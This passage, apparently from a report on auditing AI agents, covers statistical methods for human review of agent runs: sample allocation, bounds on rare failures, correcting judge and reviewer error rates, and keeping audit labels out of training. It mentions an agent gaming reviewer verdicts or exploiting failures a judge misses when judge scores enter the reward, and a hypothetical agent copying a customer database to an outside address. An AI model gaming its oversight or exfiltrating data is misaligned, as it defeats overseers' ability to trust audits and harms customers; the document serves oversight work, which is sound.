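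A developer needs to know h in each group to calculate the best split, but h is what the reviews are meant to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore treats Neyman allocation as an ideal that nobody can apply directly before an audit. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, recommends a pilot that takes a few samples from each group to estimate the standard deviations, then allocating the rest of the budget based on those estimates.

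A poor guess does little harm here. If the developer splits the reviews 28 to 72 but the true rates are 20% and 5%, the standard error is 2.4 points, still slightly less than for a random sample.

Real suspicion scores may also separate good runs from bad ones less well than the example assumes. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty to sort test questions into groups before measuring a larger model's accuracy. Sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the mean squared error to 91.4% of what uniform sampling gave, and an approximate Neyman allocation cut it to 83.7%. The Neyman allocation would therefore need about one-sixth fewer labels to reach the same error as uniform sampling. In the refund example, the mean squared error falls to 49% of what uniform sampling gives.

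*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) likewise finds that the gain depends on the runs and on the judge, because the scores help only if they track where human verdicts vary. The gain can be small with the best machine judge in Advani's study. If that judge flagged 13% of the hidden failures and 8% of the sound runs, and 7% of passes were hidden failures, the best split of reviewer hours would lower the standard error by less than 1%.

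Kim reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. If a judge's ratings explain a share R² of the variation in human ratings, then having the judge rate a very large number of runs can reduce the human reviews needed to 1 − R² of the original number, but no further. With 2,000 judged runs and an R² of 0.7, 65 human reviews give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the judge, but with an R² of 0.1 they are equivalent to only about 72. Giving more human reviews to the groups where the judge predicts human ratings less well saves up to another 12.9% in Kim's calculations when R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

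Developers may already have a usable suspicion score that nobody looks at. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 simulated conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, but human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the agent's built-in judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. These notes had no effect because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

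A flag on 57% of conversations is too common to be a precise measure of faults. But 105 of the notes were about how the agent handled order confirmations, and a developer could sample those conversations separately to estimate how many contained a real fault.

### What a small sample can't show

If reviewers read m runs and find no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/m, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For 100 clean reviews, this is 2.95%, so up to 236 of the 8,000 passes could be hidden failures. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 runs and find no failures, which takes 2,000 hours. If reviewers detect only 90% of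 failures, the limit rises to about 3/(0.9m).

The rule matters for the 28–72 split because reviewers may well find no failures in the unflagged group. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of finding none in 72 reviews is 23%. The usual formula would then give the group a standard error of zero, as if the developer knew that it contained no failures, even though its failure rate could be as high as 4% by the rule of three.

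Random sampling is very unlikely to catch very rare events. If one of the 10,000 runs contains a serious violation, such as the agent copying the whole customer database to an outside address, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. Reviewers would have to read 5,000 runs for a 50% chance. A developer worried about a particular rare event does better to write a rule that searches every log for it and have people read the matches.

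Comparing two checkpoints also takes many reviewer hours, because each estimate has its own sampling error. Suppose that h rises from 5% to 15% during training. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, reviewers need to read about 140 passes at each checkpoint, which takes 93 hours per checkpoint. With 100 passes at each, they would miss the rise about a third of the time. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, they would need about 435 passes, or 290 hours, per checkpoint. A developer with fewer reviewer hours can audit fewer checkpoints and spend more time on each, but would notice changes later.

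### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss some failures and object to some sound runs, so the share of runs they flag is not the share that failed. If q is the flagged share, the corrected estimate is

(q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where specificity is the share of sound runs that the reviewer passes. The formula comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

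When failures are rare, most of the error in q comes from false alarms. If 5% of passes are hidden failures, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.95, reviewers will correctly flag 4.5% of the passes and wrongly flag another 4.75%. That makes q 9.25%, almost twice the true rate. The correction gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.05, which is the true rate.

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs whose true verdict is known, and those estimates have errors too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for these errors. By their variance formula, the corrected figure of 5% would have a standard error of 4.2 percentage points if the developer reviewed 100 passes and tested the reviewers on another 100 sound runs and 50 failures. Nearly all of the uncertainty added by the estimates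 comes from specificity, since most of the runs are sound. Lee and colleagues suggest testing a few runs of each kind first, then choosing how many more of each to test so that the interval is as short as possible.

Removing the false alarms often takes fewer reviewer hours, which is why the procedure includes second readings. In this example, reviewers would flag about nine of the 100 passes, and rereading those takes six hours. If the second reader catches every false alarm and keeps every real failure, specificity becomes 1 and the correction simplifies to q divided by 0.9. The standard error then falls from 4.2 points to 2.3.

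Rereading flagged runs doesn't recover failures that the first reader missed, but having two people read the same runs independently gives an estimate of how many were missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two annotators label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores. One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common. The first annotator therefore caught eight of the second's nine, which suggests a sensitivity of about 89%, and the second caught eight of the first's 15, which suggests about 53%. These figures are rough because they come from very few defects. They are also probably too high, because any defect that was hard for both annotators to spot drops out of the calculation, although one false alarm among the flags would slightly lower one of the two figures.

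Developers can use the same formula on a machine judge's flags, which costs nothing per run, but it fails when the judge is too weak to tell sound runs from faulty ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires that sensitivity and specificity not add up to exactly 1. If they do, the judge flags sound and faulty runs equally often and the formula's denominator is zero. The formula also fails for a check that flags nothing, such as the coffee brand's quality gate. There q is zero, so the corrected rate can't be above zero, even though people had confirmed 23 defects.

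### Error rates that go out of date

A judge's or reviewer's sensitivity is an average over the failures the agent makes, so it can change when the agent does. Suppose reviewers detect 95% of skipped identity checks and 50% of false statements. If an agent's hidden failures are half of each kind, the reviewers' sensitivity is 72.5%. After further training, the agent rarely skips the check, and false statements make up 90% of its hidden failures. Sensitivity is now 54.5%, although the reviewers are as careful as before. If they flag 5% of runs and raise no false alarms, the true rate of hidden failures is 9.2%, but an estimate using the old sensitivity would be 6.9%.

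Models differ widely in where they fail. On the same escape rooms in MAADBench, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong puzzle 34% of the time and misread clues less than 2% of the time, while for DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 0% and 54%. Ma and colleagues conclude that recorded runs and their labels go out of date as models change, and built their benchmark so that researchers can generate new ones.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on each kind stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those error rates change. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Mistral Large's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma's.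 A perfect judge scores 1 on this measure and a coin toss scores 0. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.094 an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of almost 11 points in the corrected estimate.

Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval excluded any advantage for it. Separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the judge's quality seemed similar for the two models and their true accuracy was nearly equal, yet shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead.

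These were two different models, and consecutive checkpoints of one agent may be more alike. But if the judge's score is part of the reward, training favours the failures the judge misses, and the judge's sensitivity may fall faster than any comparison of unrelated models would suggest.

This is a reason to use a judge's flags to choose which runs to review, but not to calculate the failure rate. If the flags get worse between checkpoints, the 28–72 split becomes less efficient, but the weighted estimate remains sound because it depends on the human verdicts and on group sizes that the developer can count. The human reviewers' sensitivity still needs retesting, which a developer can do at each checkpoint by planting known failures in new runs, mixing those runs into the sample, and leaving them out of the estimate.

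### Keeping the audit out of training

The audit's labels would make good training data, but an agent or judge trained on them will do better on the audited runs than on others, so those runs will no longer show how it behaves in general. If the developer trains the judge on the labels, its sensitivity measured on the same runs will be too high. And if the reviewers' verdicts become a regular part of the reward, the developer will have no independent way to check whether the agent is gaming them.

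Kim draws the same distinction between active learning, where people label the examples that will improve a model most, and evaluation, where the human verdicts are what is being measured. The developer can keep separate sets of labels for these two uses. Runs that reviewers read to find failures can go into training, since nobody uses them to estimate h, while the random sample stays out of training.

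Using audit results to choose between checkpoints can bias the audit even if no labels are used in training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true h of 10%, and reviewers read 100 passes from each. The lowest measured h will average only 5% to 6%, by chance alone. Reviewers should therefore read a new sample from the chosen checkpoint before the developer reports its h.

If the developer repairs only the faults that reviewers notice in an audit, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones those reviewers can't see, and later audit results will look better than they should. Occasionally bringing in a reviewer with different expertise provides some protection against this.

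### Signs that call for more step review

A rising pass rate doesn't by itself show that the agent's work has improved. If the pass rate goes from 80% to 90% while h, the share of passing runs that should have failed, goes from 10% to 20%, the share of all runs that pass correctly stays at 72%. Whenever the pass rate jumps, the next audit should be large enough to tell whether the work improved or h rose.

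Failures in the unflagged group are a more specific warning. At the assumed rate of 2%, reviewers should find one or two in 72 runs. If they find five, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, some kind of failure probably no longer raises the suspicion score. Reviewers should then look mostly at unflagged runs until someone identifies that kind of failure.

Some signs take almost no reviewer time to watch because a program can compute them for all 10,000 runs, such as the number of tool calls per refund, the length of the agent's messages and the share of refunds with an identity lookup. A sudden change in any of them may be harmless, but a few hours of reading will usually explain it. A growing difference between two scorers that learned from different data deserves the same attention, because a second scorer exposed the false progress in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues.

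The sample also needs more second readings if reviewers start to miss planted failures, disagree more often or describe a fault that fits none of their categories, because the old sensitivity figures no longer apply. The same is true after any change in what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent could only look up bookings last month but can now issue refunds, it can fail in new ways, and no earlier audit has measured how often reviewers catch those failures.
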